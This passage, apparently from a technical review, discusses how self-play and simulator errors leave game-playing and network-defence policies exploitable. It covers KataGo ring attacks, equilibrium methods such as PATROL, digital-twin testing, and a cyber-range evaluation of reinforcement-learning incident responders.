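An equilibrium policy has to play well in every position that an opponent can bring about, but self-play trains it only in the positions that two learners reach together. For example, if neither copy of the Go program KataGo has a reason to build or surround a large ring of stones, few training games will expose the network's errors in judging one.

The inspection game has the same problem on a small scale. Once the attacker has struck, nothing the inspector does affects the payoff. If the attacker in training strikes in period 1 in 99 games out of 100, the inspector can learn about period 2 from only one game in 100. An attacker that waits will then face an inspector with hardly any training for that period. The inspector's average score would not reveal this weakness, because it comes almost entirely from the other 99 games.

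The evidence for this explanation in Go is partly a process of elimination. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for deciding whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. The transformer result counts against that suggestion. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as the likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same strength and habits discourages exploration, but they did not test this by training a Go program with another method.

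Ju and colleagues trained their networks for full-sized Go on a million games between strong humans instead of self-play, and the ordinary convolutional network still lost to the ring attack most of the time. This suggests that self-play isn't the only cause of the weakness. If human experts also rarely build such rings, the common cause would be a lack of them in the training games. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the hardened defenders trained on many rings. They learned to handle those but failed on rings with a different shape inside, which human players find equally easy to answer.

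### What defenders can say in reply

KataGo used plain self-play with search, and both Go papers suggest that methods such as PSRO or DeepNash might find and remove weaknesses like the ring. This is plausible because PSRO's best-response step is itself a new attack on a frozen defender. Neither paper tested these methods, and at 2,200 GPU-days per attack, seven rounds would use as much compute as KataGo's entire training.

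A second reply is that the Go attackers played a vast number of games against an exact copy of the defender, which an intruder can't do without the defender's network. This is a good reason to keep a security policy private and to update it, but doing so is not complete protection. The ring attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero, a program it had never trained on, and the human expert needed no access to the network. Tseng and colleagues also suggest defences that adapt during deployment while an attacker is still learning.

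Searching directly for game settings in which a policy does badly might take less computation than training a full attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that does this without any training and works with any kind of agent.

Guo and colleagues argue that retraining against known attackers can't work in general, because each retrained defender invites a new attacker. They show that alternately retraining the defender and the attacker need not converge, even in simple zero-sum games. This happened in the inspection game, where the inspector and attacker kept switching to best responses. Their method, PATROL, is designed to reach a Nash equilibrium from the start. They prove that it converges to one and that the resulting policy has a guaranteed minimum performance against any attacker. They report that PATROL resisted attacks better than self-play and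 fictitious play in matrix games, simulated robot contests and the video game StarCraft II.

The guarantee applies only to the policy that training approaches in the limit. In practice, training stops after a finite time, when the neural network may still be some distance from equilibrium, and the proof doesn't measure that distance. Designers still have to test the finished policy by attacking it, which gives only a lower bound on how exploitable it is. PATROL's formal model also assumes that both players see the state of the game, which is doubtful or false for patrols and intrusions.

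Equilibrium guarantees also cover only the moves the rules allow. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that can remove some of a player's actions during small poker games and other contests. Agents trained by NFSP, Q-learning and other methods were all brittle. In the poker games, a targeted adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Further training did not restore the agents' performance. An intruder could do something similar by disabling the defender's isolation command before attacking, and a policy may be unprepared for this even if it has zero exploitability in the original game.

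### An equilibrium of the wrong game

A simulator can also get the ordinary moves wrong. Suppose that inspections in the three-period game catch a strike only three times out of four, and that the designer's model assumed they always do. A strike during an inspection now costs the attacker only $0.75-0.25=0.5$ on average. The equilibrium inspector from the faulty model inspects in period 1 with probability 3/7, so an attacker that strikes at once gains

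$$\tfrac47-\tfrac37\times\tfrac12=\tfrac{5}{14}\approx0.36.$$

In the model, no attacker could gain more than 1/7. Backward induction on the corrected game gives a value of 4/19, or about 0.21, for an inspector that inspects in period 1 with probability 10/19. An exact test in the simulator would measure the old policy's exploitability as 0, but in the real game it is about 0.15.

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform designed to find such errors in network defence. CSLE builds a digital twin, a copy of a network that runs the same software and configuration on virtual machines, with automated clients and attackers. It runs attacks in the twin, records the alerts and other measurements, and fits a simulation model to them. The defender learns in the simulation, where an action takes milliseconds instead of several minutes. CSLE then tests the learned policy in the twin. If the policy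 does badly, the platform collects more measurements to improve the model and repeats the cycle.

Hammar tried this on four tasks: controlling traffic, dividing a network into zones, restoring compromised servers and choosing how many copies of a service to run. Three of the six learning problems had attackers that adapt, and Hammar trained the two sides with fictitious play or PPO. Policies did slightly worse in the twin than in simulation, but the gap was always small. The T-FP intrusion policy had also performed similarly in simulation and on its emulated network.

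The paper also bounds the damage from a wrong model. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and pair of actions, and $\beta$ the largest absolute reward in one step. For any pair of policies, the expected total reward in the model differs from the true one by at most

$$\frac{\alpha\gamma\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is $9{,}900\alpha$. An error of 0.02 in the probabilities gives a bound of 198, but two total rewards can never differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore of little use unless the model is extremely accurate.

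Hammar's experiment is more encouraging. The chance that an attack step compromises the system was 0.01 in the twin, and Hammar trained defenders in simulations that used other values. Small errors in this value noticeably changed the performance that the simulation predicted, but the resulting policies did almost equally well in the twin. An imperfect model may therefore produce a good policy but a wrong estimate of its performance. However, Hammar never ran the policies on a production network, for safety and operational reasons, and the attackers choose from a fixed list of automated commands.

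### A defender that shuts down too much

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and tested them on a network of 37 virtual machines that they hadn't trained on directly. For two hours, an automated attack tool tried to spread through the network while simulated employees sent email and opened files. Each defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. It received a penalty for every machine the attacker controlled and for every machine it took out of service.

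They trained two versions by reinforcement learning, one on perfect alerts and the other on alerts with 1 per cent false alarms and 1 per cent missed attacks. They compared both with a rule that responded to every alert, with doing nothing, and with five experienced people. The table gives the average total cost with simulated employees present. One attacker explored widely, and the other took the quickest route to a payroll server.

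| Defender | Exploring attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Responds to every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained on perfect alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Trained on noisy alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Human operators | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The policy trained on perfect alerts was the worst defender in both columns, even though it stopped the attacker about as well as the humans did. Nearly all its cost came from shutting down healthy machines. In the simulator an alert always meant an attack, but on the test network there were false alarms for each type of attack step in 3.3 per cent of time steps. Training with a little noise cut the cost by 40 per cent against the exploring attacker and by more than half against the direct one.

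Doing nothing still beat every automated defender against the direct attacker and roughly equalled the humans. This attacker reached few valuable machines, and the scenario gave heavy weight to keeping services running. The human figures come from only two or three people per column, and the noise-trained policy's results against the exploring attacker varied enormously between runs. Even so, the false-alarm problem is large enough to be convincing, and a test inside the training simulator could not have revealed it.

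The attack tool in this study doesn't learn, so the test covers errors in the model but not an attacker that looks for weaknesses in the policy. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 25 specialists, notes that most training environments for network defenders also use attackers with fixed strategies. It divides the gap between simulator and network into two parts. The first is how realistic the machines, users and attackers are, and the second is how the designer turns a continuously running network into observations, actions, rewards and time steps. An accurate copy of the network can still train a bad defender if, for example, the time steps hide which event came first.

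Training a new attacker on an emulated network would combine the two kinds of test, but because each step takes 30 seconds, it would be as slow as training a defender there. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026), which studies automated attackers, also says that building a faithful replica of every target network would be too expensive, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure a replica's faithfulness.

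*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains a defender directly on an emulated network instead of using a simulator first, which avoids errors from a separate simulation model. The network has real software, real vulnerabilities and simulated employees, and the method checks for new events at intervals of less than ten seconds. The paper calls this test bed an operational network, but notes that it is not a production network with real users and attackers.
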